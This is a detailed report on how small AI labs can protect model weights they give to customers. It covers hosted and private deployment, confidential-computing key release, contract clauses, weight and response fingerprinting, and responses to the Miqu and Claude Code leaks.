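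Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security equivalent to its own, including logs, outside testing, an approval process for deploying models, and protection against insiders. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, which probably helps it get such terms. Goldman notes that Mistral has no comparable backer, and a lab of 60 people will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract. It can still compare providers, keep its own encryption keys where the service allows it, and avoid storing the weights with more than one provider.

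A lab that owns its machines doesn't depend on a cloud provider's staff to run them, but it has to do their work itself. Mistral has trained models in its own data center south of Paris since early 2026. Its technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, described fixing trays of processors and fiber connections there, so the company now has to control who can physically touch the hardware. The Decoder reported in February that some of Mistral's services still ran on American providers' servers, and according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*, Mensch planned in September to keep renting computers while the company built more of its own.

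Weights are also harder to protect when the same machines both serve customers and train models. The Decoder reports that Mistral's infrastructure is meant to serve customers during the day and train new models at night on the same chips. Serving customers requires an outside connection, whereas training an unreleased model should need almost none. If Mistral does this with closed models, it has to change the network rules every evening and erase leftover copies every morning. One failed script could leave an unreleased model on a machine that customers can reach.

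## Giving customers and partners access

The leaked Miqu copy was already held by another company, so nothing Mistral did inside its own network could have stopped the leak. A lab's access lists, logs and limits on outgoing data cover only the machines it controls. Once a customer has the weight files, the customer's administrators decide who can open them, and usually only the customer can notice a suspicious transfer.

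A lab avoids this problem if it keeps the files and has customers send prompts over the internet, but many customers refuse to work that way.

### Why labs hand out models early

The main reason to give customers access is revenue. Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centers and cloud environments, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, gets about 85 percent of its revenue from private deployments, meaning installations on machines or cloud accounts that the customer controls. That figure is an estimate from *Cohere Private Deployments Shift Capex* by Sacra, an investor-research site. Even if the estimate is quite inaccurate, Cohere couldn't move everyone to a hosted service without risking much of its business. Private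 deployment also saves a young lab money, because the customer pays for the processors.

Some clients won't send their data out at all. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* reports that in May 2026 Mensch told the French National Assembly that France could not let Mythos, Anthropic's limited-access model for finding security flaws, scan its military's source code. His argument was about dependence on an American company, but an army may be just as unwilling to send its code to a server in Paris. Mistral aims its sales pitch at such clients, promising in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* that they can use AI "without exposing their most valuable knowledge to anyone outside their own walls".

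Labs also want feedback, since early customers find faults that a small staff would miss. But a lab that mainly wants feedback has little reason to share the weights, because it can get feedback without them. Companies and government bodies tested Mistral Large 4 during its preview, when customers could reach it only through an API, and Mistral used the preview to improve the model before publishing it, according to Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026).

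### Five forms of access

| Form | Who can copy the file | Who would notice | What the customer gains | What it costs the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own hosted service | The lab's staff, and its cloud provider's if it rents machines | The lab | Nothing to install, and always the latest version | Processors, and customers who won't send data out |
| A large cloud's marketplace | Also the cloud company's staff | The cloud company | One bill and one contract for many services | A share of the price, and a copy in another company's hands |
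| A dedicated installation in the customer's cloud account | The customer's administrators, and possibly the cloud company's staff | The customer, if someone reads the logs | Data stay in an account it controls | Support for each installation, and no view of what happens there |
| Files on the customer's machines | Anyone who administers the machines or their backups | The customer, or nobody | Full control, even with no internet connection | Nearly all control over the copy |
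| The same, with encrypted weights | Someone who attacks the hardware or controls the key | The key service logs each release, but a physical attack may leave no trace there | Data stay on site | Engineering work, a key service and a narrower choice of hardware |

Under Cohere's (2025) published terms for cloud marketplace sales, the cloud company hosts and manages the service through which customers reach the models. Mistral sells its models through Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM (Russo, *Mistral spreads across enterprise AI platforms*). Many of these models are open-weight, so extra copies do no harm. But for a closed model, each new marketplace probably gives another company a copy of the weights.

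A dedicated installation in the customer's cloud account protects the weights only slightly better than putting the files on the customer's own machines. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* treats both as private deployments, and in both the customer manages the infrastructure. An administrator at the customer who can open the storage can copy the model from either. The cloud's advantages are that it can log every access to a file if the customer switches logging on, and that its machines are in a building the customer's employees normally can't enter.

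Cohere sends a customer all the components once the contract is signed, and setup typically takes less than a day, according to its *Private deployments*. Cohere's *Private Deployment* says the customer receives a license key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold the model and the software to run it. The customer can then copy the containers within its own environment so that the running system needs no outside connection, according to Cohere's *Single Container on Private Clouds*. The license key therefore controls who can download the model, but it can't by itself control what they do with it afterwards.

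Cutting the system off from the internet helps protect the customer's data and makes it harder for an outside intruder to send the weights out. It does little to stop an employee from copying them to a portable disk. It also prevents the lab from monitoring the system remotely, so the lab would probably learn of a leak only from the customer or the public.

Vetting customers is another safeguard, but how much it helps depends heavily on how they access the model. Partners with access to Mistral's specialized version of Large 4 can use it for tasks such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws. Arab48 reports that Mistral vets these partners and lets them test only systems they own or have explicit permission to examine. Mistral can enforce that rule if partners use the model through an API, but if they have the files, it has to rely on their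 honesty and on how well they guard their own machines.

### How confidential computing works

To run a model, an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights into memory that an administrator can read. Confidential computing decrypts them in protected memory, which the processors encrypt with keys the administrator never receives.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence for a model on a customer's machines:

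1. The lab encrypts the weights and prepares the software that will run the model. It also sets the conditions for releasing the decryption key, including which versions of the software and hardware it accepts.
2. The customer switches on the protection in its processors and starts the lab's software in the protected area. The weights are still unreadable.
3. A checking service sends the machine a random number. The processors answer with a signed report that contains the number and short codes computed from the software that is running. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old report.
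4. The checking service compares the report with the lab's conditions. It rejects unapproved software, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the protected area over an encrypted connection.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts to accept prompts.

The report is hard to forge because each AI processor signs it with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip and that never leaves it. The customer's administrators can still switch the machine off or block its network, but they can't read the weights with their normal tools. The lab can't see the customer's prompts or the model's answers either.

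The customer has to trust the lab's software, since it can't see everything that happens inside the protected area. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against malicious software from the model's developer, and suggests cautious customers may want to review the source code. A flaw in the lab's software could also expose the weights. The lab therefore has to keep updating it, and each update changes the codes that the checking service should accept.

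Control of the key service is even more important. In Nvidia's design, the service can run on the customer's premises, which suits a site without an internet connection. But anyone who can change the service's rules could approve a program that writes the decrypted weights to disk, and Nvidia lists a compromised key administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover. So the lab should administer the service itself or choose an independent company to do it, even if the machine is in the customer's building.

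The check also typically happens only once, when the system starts. A lab that ends a contract can refuse to release the key at the next start, but the machine may keep running the model until somebody restarts it. The lab can limit this by building an expiry date into its software.

Companies now sell products based on this technology, which RAND still considered unready in mid-2024. Google Cloud uses it to offer Gemini models in customers' data centers. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Deepgram, a voice AI company that uses it to encrypt its weights on customers' premises, so the largest developers aren't the only customers for this hardware.

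### How much it slows a model down

Published measurements of the performance loss range from about 1 to about 40 percent, depending on the processor and how well it is set up. Two sets of tests used Nvidia's Blackwell processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on one server with the protection on and off, and *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives Nvidia's own results.

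The other three used the older H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests two models on a rented cloud machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares ordinary processors with AI processors. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studies a machine that keeps switching between models.

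| Tests | Processor | Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Answering prompts, good setup | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Answering prompts, poor setup | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Training on eight processors | 10–13% |
| Nvidia | B300 (Blackwell) | Answering prompts | 1–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Answering prompts | 4–8% |
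| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Answering prompts at a fixed rate | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Switching between models | 31–41% |

Some of these figures differ from those in the papers, which measure the gap as a percentage of the slower, protected speed. For example, Wang and colleagues report a gap of 21.1 percent for the larger of their two models. Its output fell from 994 to 820 tokens per second, a drop of 17.5 percent. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

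The protection mainly slows communication rather than calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the main processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for every step of an answer, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the instructions so that the B200 received them all at once, the protection added less than 4 percent. Avoidable delays like this account for most of the difference between a good setup and a poor one. Switching models is also slow, because the machine has to move a whole weight file across the encrypted connection each time.

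The lowest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and Nvidia makes the processors. Their results are plausible because the tests changed only the protection, but a small lab may not have anyone who can reproduce such a careful setup. Wang and colleagues, who work for a Mozilla subsidiary, are more cautious. They suggest starting with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic.

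All these tests measured speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee held, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without enabling Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

### Physical access

Research published in 2025 exposed weaknesses in these protections against people with physical access to the machine. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that work by Daniel Genkin, a professor there, revealed major hardware vulnerabilities in this class of technology, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sell. AMD does not plan a fix, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

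This is less serious in a large cloud data center, where an attacker must get past the cloud company's guards and find the right machine among thousands. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the building, the cameras and the visitor log, so its staff can be alone with the machine for as long as they like. Nvidia calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for a model's developer, yet on-premises deployment gives that owner the physical access the technology doesn't defend against.

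Encrypted weights are still far safer than ordinary files, because a thief has to attack hardware, which takes skill and preparation. An enthusiastic employee would be unlikely to manage that. A competitor that bought access in order to steal the model might, and so might an intelligence service with an agent on the customer's staff.

A lab can reduce the risk by asking the customer to put the servers in an independent company's data center or in a locked cage that two people have to open together. A customer that wants the model in its own building mainly to protect its data may agree, since these conditions also protect the data.

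### What Mistral's and Cohere's contracts require

A contract gives the customer a reason to follow the rules when the lab can't enforce them itself. The current terms of Mistral and Cohere show what smaller labs ask for. Mistral has one set of terms for products on a customer's own infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026) and another, *Partner-served deployment terms* (Mistral AI, 2026), for models that a customer gets through a cloud company or reseller. Cohere's *Client License Agreement* applies to products bought through partners.

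| | Mistral, customer's infrastructure | Mistral, through a partner | Cohere, through a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Once a year, with 10 business days' notice | Once a year, with 30 business days' notice, if the customer runs a reseller's copy itself | 10 days' notice |
| Leak of the weights | Report it immediately, even if only suspected | Report it immediately | No specific deadline |
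| When the contract ends | Not covered in these terms | Destroy all copies and certify it within 7 days | Delete within 5 days and certify it on request |
| Money | The customer pays for reasonable steps to limit the damage | No cap on liability for breaking the license or confidentiality | Caps only Cohere's own liability |

Cohere and Mistral both leave most security decisions to the customer. Cohere makes customers solely responsible for securing their own environments. Mistral's terms for customer infrastructure describe its advice on configuring machines as "recommendations only". Its partner terms require customers who can access the weights to protect them at least as well as their own information of similar sensitivity. That standard is demanding for a bank but could be weak for a startup with poor security, although the terms also require reasonable care.

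Neither company's terms require a list of the people who can read the weight files. Cohere comes closest by limiting use to the customer's employees and contractors and forbidding shared logins. But a login to use the model is different from permission to open the folder that contains it. A customer might have 500 registered users who can only send prompts, and four system administrators who never use the model but can copy all of it. A lab that hands over files should ask for the names of everyone with that access and require the customer to get the lab's approval before adding anyone else.

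Audits are also better at checking payment than at finding stolen copies. Customers' quarterly reports to Mistral count units such as seats, pages or nodes, depending on what they bought. An auditor can find that a company runs the model on ten machines when it paid for six. But thirty business days' notice gives anyone with an unauthorized copy six weeks to hide it, and even on a surprise visit an auditor wouldn't find a disk kept at an employee's home.

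Deletion clauses are more useful because they reduce the number of unneeded copies that honest customers keep. Mistral's partner terms also cover versions that the customer has adapted, so a customer that has spent months training the model on its own data has to destroy the result within a week of the contract's end. This gives the customer a strong reason to renew and some reason to keep a copy secretly. Neither company's clause covers a version that becomes obsolete during the contract, so a lab should add a deletion date for each version.

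Mistral's partner terms don't limit what either side may owe for breaking the license or the confidentiality clause. But to recover its losses, the lab still has to show how much the leak cost it, and the customer has to be able to pay. If a leak costs a lab €20 million in sales and the customer is a startup with €2 million in the bank, the lab can recover at most a tenth of its loss, after suing one of its first customers. The employee who posted the file probably has much less money.

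A penalty also binds only the people who agreed to it, and thousands of strangers who have no contract with the lab may download a leaked model within days. Copyright or trade-secret law may give the lab some claim against them, but it would have to find them first. Even if the customer paid the full penalty, every copy would keep working. A contract is therefore most useful before a leak, when it can require the customer to limit access and warn its staff, and in the first hours afterwards, when prompt notice may let the lab get the first posting removed before it spreads. Mistral also tells customers in its partner terms that it uses watermarks to trace the models it gives them, which may deter some people from leaking a copy.

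### Imitation through hosted access

Even if a lab keeps the weights file to itself, a customer can imitate the model by sending it many prompts, saving the answers, and training another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original, particularly on the kinds of questions the customer asked. It will usually be worse at everything else.

Both companies prohibit this in some form. Cohere's agreement bars customers from using the model's output to train a competing model or to generate training data for large language models. Mistral's partner terms forbid attempts to extract or steal the model. These clauses are hard to enforce because a lab that suspects a rival of imitation has to show where the rival's training data came from.

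If the lab hosts the model, it has a chance to notice someone trying to imitate it. The lab can limit how many prompts each account sends and look for accounts that ask about every subject in turn. However, a large customer with many departments can look much the same, and an imitator can spread the work over several accounts. If the model runs on the customer's machines, the lab normally sees none of the prompts, even if the weights are encrypted. A lab that gives customers encrypted weights therefore protects the file but loses its best means of detecting imitation. It also can't see whether anyone is using the model to do harm.

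For most labs, imitation is still less damaging than a leak. An imitator has to pay for the answers and the training and ends up with an inferior model, while a thief gets the whole model at once and can give it to everybody.

### A bank that wants an unreleased model

In May 2026 The Star reported that Mistral was in talks with European banks about an unreleased model for finding security flaws. Suppose a lab of 80 people has built a similar model and plans to keep it closed for at least a year. A bank wants to run the model on its own servers because it won't send the source code of its payment systems to anyone.

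The lab should first find out whether the model is useful to the bank. It can offer a month's trial on its hosted service, using public open-source code. If the bank loses interest, no copy of the model will have left the lab. The trial also shows how much capacity the bank would need.

If the bank wants to continue, encrypted weights on its own servers are the best fit, because its source code has to stay in the building and it still doesn't need readable weights. A dedicated service that the lab manages, like Cohere's Model Vault, would keep the weights under the lab's control, but the code would have to leave the bank. Unencrypted files on the bank's servers would keep the code inside, but any of the bank's system administrators could copy the model. A leak would cost the lab up to a year of sales and give criminals a tool for finding flaws in other companies' systems.

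The bank then has to buy suitable servers. Suppose it would need 30 processors at peak times without encryption, and each server holds eight, so four servers are enough. If encryption reduces throughput by 3 percent, the bank needs 31 processors, which still fit in four servers. At a loss of 17.5 percent it needs 37 processors and a fifth server, and at 35 percent, a plausible result of a poor setup, it needs 47 and a sixth. A few weeks of an engineer's time on the setup could therefore save the bank from buying two more servers.

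The lab should make the sale depend on these conditions:

- The lab or an independent company administers the key service. The bank can host it but can't change its rules.
- The servers are in a locked cage with a camera, and two people have to be present to open it.
- The bank names everyone who can enter the cage or administer the servers, and tells the lab before adding anyone.
- The software stops after 30 days unless the lab renews its approval.
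- The bank reports any suspected breach within 24 hours and accepts an audit at two days' notice.
- The bank deletes each version within a week of receiving the next.

A large bank may object to the short notice for audits, and the lab could give way on that because an audit would probably not find a stolen copy. The bank may also want to review the lab's software before running it next to its payment systems. The lab should agree to this reasonable request under a confidentiality agreement, because the software is far less valuable than the weights.

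If the lab planned to publish the model in six weeks, the extra work would hardly be worthwhile. The bank could wait, or the lab could give it ordinary files under a simple contract and risk losing a few weeks of exclusivity. If the model were much better at finding flaws than anything the public could download, a foreign state might try to reach the servers through someone on the bank's staff. The lab should then offer only hosted access, even if it loses the sale.

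The key service is the only condition the lab shouldn't compromise on. A bank that controls the release of the key can access the weights, so if the bank insists on running the service alone, the lab should treat its request like a request for ordinary files.

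## Tracing a leaked copy and responding to it

If a customer's copy leaks despite these precautions, a weight watermark, which is a hidden mark in the model's weights or behavior, can help the lab prove that the model is its own. A recipient fingerprint, a watermark that differs for each recipient, can also show whose copy leaked. Neither prevents copying, since a marked file runs as well as an unmarked one. Before a leak, a mark can only deter people who know about it.

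### Where to put a mark

| Mark | What the lab needs to check it | Use after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | The file and a secret key | Can identify the recipient |
| In answers to secret prompts | A way to send the model prompts | Can identify the recipient, even if someone hosts the model without sharing the file |
| In generated text | Enough text | Can show that a particular model wrote the text |

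Watermarks in generated text rarely help trace leaked weights. The software that runs the model adds the watermark by slightly changing how it picks each word, and anyone who has the weights can run them with software that doesn't. Watermarks are more useful for detecting when someone has trained another model on the original's output, because that model can inherit the watermark.

### A mark in the weights

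Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first method for hiding a watermark in a neural network. The lab chooses the bits it wants to hide, such as a customer's code, and a secret matrix X, a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, it multiplies each weight w in one layer by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

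sⱼ = Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + Xⱼ₃w₃ + …

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

For example, if the weights are 0.137, −0.482, 0.291 and 0.700, and a row contains the numbers 1.5, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5, multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding the products gives about 0.15. The sum is positive, so the bit is 1. If someone quantizes the weights to 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the sum falls to 0.08 and the bit is still 1. Quantization might have flipped the bit if the original sum had been closer to zero.

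An unmarked model gives random bits, so the lab has to train the weights until every sum has the right sign. Training normally reduces a loss, E₀, which measures the model's mistakes. Uchida and colleagues add a second term, R, which measures how far the weights are from carrying the right bits:

E = E₀ + λR

R = −Σ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sⱼ))

Here bⱼ is the bit the lab wants, and yⱼ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the lab wants a 1, only the −log yⱼ term remains. This term is about 0.62 when the sum is 0.15 and less than 0.01 when the sum is 5, so training pushes the sum well above zero. If the lab wants a 0, training pushes the sum below zero. λ, which was 0.01 in the main tests, sets how much weight training gives the mark relative to the model's ordinary task.

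The team hid a 256-bit mark in a small image classifier. The classifier's error rate was 7.97 percent with the mark and 8.04 percent without it. All 256 bits were readable after further training, and after the team set 65 percent of the marked layer's weights to zero. When they set 80 percent to zero, two bits were wrong. In a preliminary test, adding a second mark to the same layer damaged between 0.4 and 30.9 percent of the first mark's bits, depending on the layer. The team didn't test quantization, which they assumed would do less damage than setting weights to zero.

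A lab can also add a mark to a finished model. Uchida and colleagues did this by training the model again for as long as the first time, and suggested that an owner could give each recipient a different mark this way. The marked model's error rate was 7.70 percent, against 7.66 percent after the same extra training without a mark. Repeating such a long run for every customer would be far too expensive for a large language model, so a lab would have to test whether a shorter run is enough. Changing the finished weights directly, without training on the original task, worked much worse, raising the error rate from 8.04 to 10.57 percent by the time every bit of the mark was readable.

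These networks were tiny compared with Miqu, so the experiments support the principle but don't show how well the method works on a large language model.

### Marks in answers to secret prompts

A response-based mark is a set of secret prompts, each with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, create one in four steps:

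1. A language model writes the beginning of an ordinary sentence, 16 tokens long. This is the secret prompt.
2. The lab ranks the tokens that its unmarked model might produce next, and sets aside the likeliest ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability.
3. It picks one of the next three tokens at random as the secret answer. The answer makes sense but is uncommon. On average, the unmarked model gave it a probability of 1.4 percent.
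4. The lab trains the model to give that answer, while keeping the weights close to the original so that its other abilities don't suffer.

Researchers put 24,576 pairs of secret prompts and responses into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, without significantly lowering its test scores. A lab needs many pairs because each check may use some up, since a company hosting a stolen model can block any secret prompt it has seen.

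Some unmarked models will give a few of the secret answers by chance. If the lab sends M prompts and claims the model only when at least m answers match, the chance of wrongly claiming an unmarked one is at most:

exp(−2(m − M/k)² ÷ M)

where k is the number of candidate answers in step 3. With 100 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 60 matches, the limit is about 7 in 10 million. The limit holds only if the lab keeps its random choices secret.

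Companies that host models often add their own instructions to every prompt. In the team's tests, these instructions cut the share of recognized pairs from 99 to 55 percent. When the team included such instructions in training, the share stayed above 98 percent.

### What survives quantization, fine-tuning and merging

Quantization seems to do little harm to these marks. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect survival for its marks, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its marks still worked in quantized models. That is encouraging for a leak like Miqu's, in which the public got only quantized files.

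Results vary much more after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 pairs and found that 77 percent survived. When they protected the model's other abilities less, 97 percent survived, but the model's test scores were lower. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that most of its models kept their marks.

*DNF* (2026) compared two older methods under the same fine-tuning. The one that uses strings of rare tokens as its secret prompts kept all its marks, while HashChain, which uses natural language, lost all of them. But a host can easily spot and refuse strings of rare tokens, so a lab has to choose between marks that last and marks that are hard to notice, or look for a compromise.

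Merging is harder on marks. Nasery and colleagues averaged their marked model with a related one in different proportions:

| Marked model's share of the mixture | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% |

HashChain did worse here too, although results differ on how much. *CTCC* (2025) found it ineffective even when the marked model made up 80 percent of the mixture, whereas in *DNF*'s tests the marks largely vanished at 50 or 60 percent, depending on the type of merge. By contrast, *FPEdit* found that a method based on barely trained tokens kept all its marks in every proportion.

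These studies mostly test their own methods against rivals, on models about a tenth of Miqu's size, so a lab should repeat the tests on its own model before relying on a mark. Many Miqu merges also differ from those tested. For example, wolfram stacked whole layers instead of averaging them, so a mark in one layer's weights should survive in any intact copy of that layer.

### When recipients pool their copies

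Recipients can defeat simple fingerprinting by comparing or combining their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that several recipients working together can produce a model whose fingerprint doesn't reliably match any of theirs. Its proposed defense alters the copies so that combining them no longer produces a good model. The study covers image-generation models, so the defense may not carry over to language models.

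For language models, Nasery and colleagues give each secret pair to a random selection of recipients instead of to one. Suppose the lab has 2,048 pairs and gives each pair to each recipient with probability 0.243. Each copy contains about 498 pairs, and any three copies have about 29 in common. If three recipients compare their copies, all three agree on those 29, so the recipients have no reason to suspect them. The lab finds the 29 and counts how many each recipient was given. The three colluders were each given all 29, while an innocent recipient was given about seven.

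In simulated attacks by three colluders out of 2,048 recipients, this method identified at least one of them almost every time. It isn't guaranteed to find all three. The number of pairs required also rises steeply with the number of colluders. By the team's formula, guaranteeing detection takes about 25 times as many pairs against four colluders as against three. A small lab with 25 customers probably has little to fear from groups of four, since the customers may not know of one another.

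### Matching a code to one of 25 recipients

Suppose a lab gives 25 customers copies with random 32-bit codes in the weights. One copy leaks, and the lab reads 32 bits from the file. There are 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible codes. The chance that one of the 24 innocent customers has exactly the code in the file is:

24 ÷ 4,294,967,296 = 0.0000000056, or about 6 in a billion

If compression or further training has damaged the mark, the lab may have to accept an imperfect match. The number of codes that differ from the one in the file by at most four bits is:

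1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449

The terms are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two, three or four bits wrong. The chance that an innocent customer has one of these codes is 24 × 41,449 ÷ 4,294,967,296, or about 2 in 10,000. This chance rises quickly if the lab tolerates more errors.

| Wrong bits allowed | Chance that an innocent customer matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 in a billion |
| 2 | 3 in a million |
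| 4 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 8 in 100 |

The lab should therefore decide how many errors to allow before it compares the codes. Longer codes also make false matches less likely. With 64 bits and eight errors allowed, the same proportion as four in 32, the chance is about 7 in a billion. The lab can also choose codes that differ from one another in at least nine places, so that no file can be within four bits of two of them. With 25 random 32-bit codes, that usually means replacing only one or two.

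These figures cover only coincidental matches, and other mistakes are more likely. An employee may have sent a customer the wrong copy or written the wrong name in the register. Even a correct match identifies only the copy, not whether an employee or contractor leaked it or an intruder stole it from the customer.

### What "watermarked" says about Miqu

Mensch described the leaked copy as "watermarked", which establishes only that Mistral claimed to have marked it. His description leaves open whether the mark was in the weights or in the model's answers, whether it differed between customers, and whether Mistral used it to find the source.

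One user in the discussion under arthurmensch's edit asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model. Mensch's wording is slight evidence against this, since he described the quantized version as watermarked. But he may have meant the file Mistral handed out and not have checked the one online. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because a well-made watermark barely changes the overall pattern of the weights and can't be read without the secret key. Saying the model was watermarked also helped Mistral whether or not the mark was readable, because it warned other customers that a leak could be traced.

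### The first hours after a leak

The lab first has to confirm that the copy is real. An engineer should save the files and the page they came from before anyone changes them, and then compare the weights with the lab's own. A quantized file won't match byte for byte, but its weights will be very close to the original's. Miqu posed an extra problem because Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, so other models based on Llama 2 would have resembled it too. In such a case, the engineer has to check that the file is closer to the lab's model than to the shared parent.

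If someone has altered the copy, the lab can compare how the copy and its own model process the same inputs. This doesn't require a planted mark. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similarity scores close to 1, the maximum, between a Llama 2 model and all the fine-tuned versions it tested. *FNF* (2026) used a related method to trace a merged model back to its parents. These methods can show that a copy descends from the lab's model, but not which customer had it, because every customer's copy comes from the same model.

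The lab next tries to find the source by reading the fingerprint, if there is one, and checking its register for who received that version and in what format. It should treat a match as a lead and ask the customer for its access logs before accusing anyone. One user in the Miqu discussion wanted Mensch to publish the employee's name. Mensch was right not to, because publishing it would not contain the copies and a mistake could ruin an innocent person's career.

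The lab also has to close the route the copy took, and it shouldn't wait for a complete explanation before acting. It can pause all deliveries of weights, block the suspected customer's downloads and ask the customer to suspend access to any other models it holds. Protecting newer models is most urgent. Miqu was four months old when it leaked, and someone who could copy it might also have been able to copy its successor.

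### Mistral's decision to leave the files up

Mistral did not publicly ask Hugging Face to remove Miqu, and Mensch's proposed edit, "Might consider attribution", changed only the description.

A user did ask Hugging Face to take the model down unless the uploader explained where it came from, in a discussion on Miqu's page titled *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing models. Others replied that they would spread the files by torrent, and one promised to upload them again if miqudev removed them. Some of this was probably bravado, but one person with a copy would be enough to put the files back online.

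Removal would therefore have achieved little, and it would have damaged developers' goodwill toward Mistral. The company depended on developers who used its open-weight models, and many of them praised Mensch's response. One called the affair a public relations win. But they were getting a free model, so their praise is weak evidence of what customers thought.

Mensch's joking edit also left it unclear whether Mistral permitted people to use the model, merely tolerated it, or reserved the right to object later. One user suggested a licence called "apache-2.0-but-leaked", after a well-known licence that permits almost any use. A company that built a product on Miqu could argue that Mistral's chief executive had asked only for credit. A lab that wants to be relaxed about a leak can avoid this ambiguity by including one sentence stating that it grants no licence.

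### Who can license a Miqu derivative

The people who adapted Miqu disagreed about whether anyone could license it. On the page for the 103-billion-weight model, wolfram claims that weights produced by a machine are not copyrightable, so nobody can grant or restrict permission to use them. 152334H assumed the opposite and, in an update, added a licence that banned merging. The version that Featherless lists forbids the merging program mergekit by name. wolfram used mergekit to build the larger model from 152334H's weights, possibly before 152334H added the licence.

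152334H's licence is probably worthless whether or not the weights are protected by copyright. If they aren't, 152334H had no copyright to license, and if they are, the likely owners are Mistral and perhaps Meta. A company that wants clear permission to use a Miqu derivative would have to get it from Mistral, and possibly from Meta as well.

wolfram's claim is one user's view of an unsettled legal question, but it matters to labs, because the usual way to get a file removed from an American website is a copyright notice. If weights turn out not to be protected, a lab will have to rely on trade-secret law, its contracts, or the website's own rules.

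### Anthropic's takedown of leaked Claude Code

Anthropic reacted very differently when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak contained no model weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported on 31 March that a file in a new release pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the mistake to a settings file that should have excluded the material. Jenkins' *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (2026) says the researcher who found the leak noticed the release because of its size, 59.8 MB.

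Copies spread on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a takedown notice under the DMCA, the American law on online copyright complaints. GitHub users can make linked personal copies of a project, called forks. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) requires copyright owners to investigate and report each fork. In very large networks of forks, however, an owner can state that all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the original. Anthropic (2025) had already used that wording in a notice about an earlier copy of the tool.

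Anthropic made a similar statement in 2026, and GitHub disabled a network of more than 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Developers then complained that they had received notices for forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which didn't contain the leaked source. The leaked copy named in the notice was probably in the same network as those forks.

Anthropic later cut the takedown to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, reposted from PCMag. That is about 1 percent of what GitHub had disabled. Some of the rest may also have contained leaked code, but Anthropic evidently wasn't prepared to insist that they did. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* suggests that Anthropic struggled to contain the copies even with the broad takedown.

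GitHub advises copyright owners to investigate thoroughly, consult a lawyer and try contacting the user before sending a takedown notice. It also warns that anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for damages. Contacting each user is too slow when thousands of copies appear in a day, but a lab still has time to check the addresses on its takedown list. If it has public projects, it should compare the list with the forks of those projects before sending it.

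Leaked weights are harder to list than leaked code because people rename, quantize and merge them. Copyright in source code is also much better established than copyright in weights, so a lab that used Anthropic's approach for leaked weights would have a weaker legal claim.

### When tolerance is reasonable

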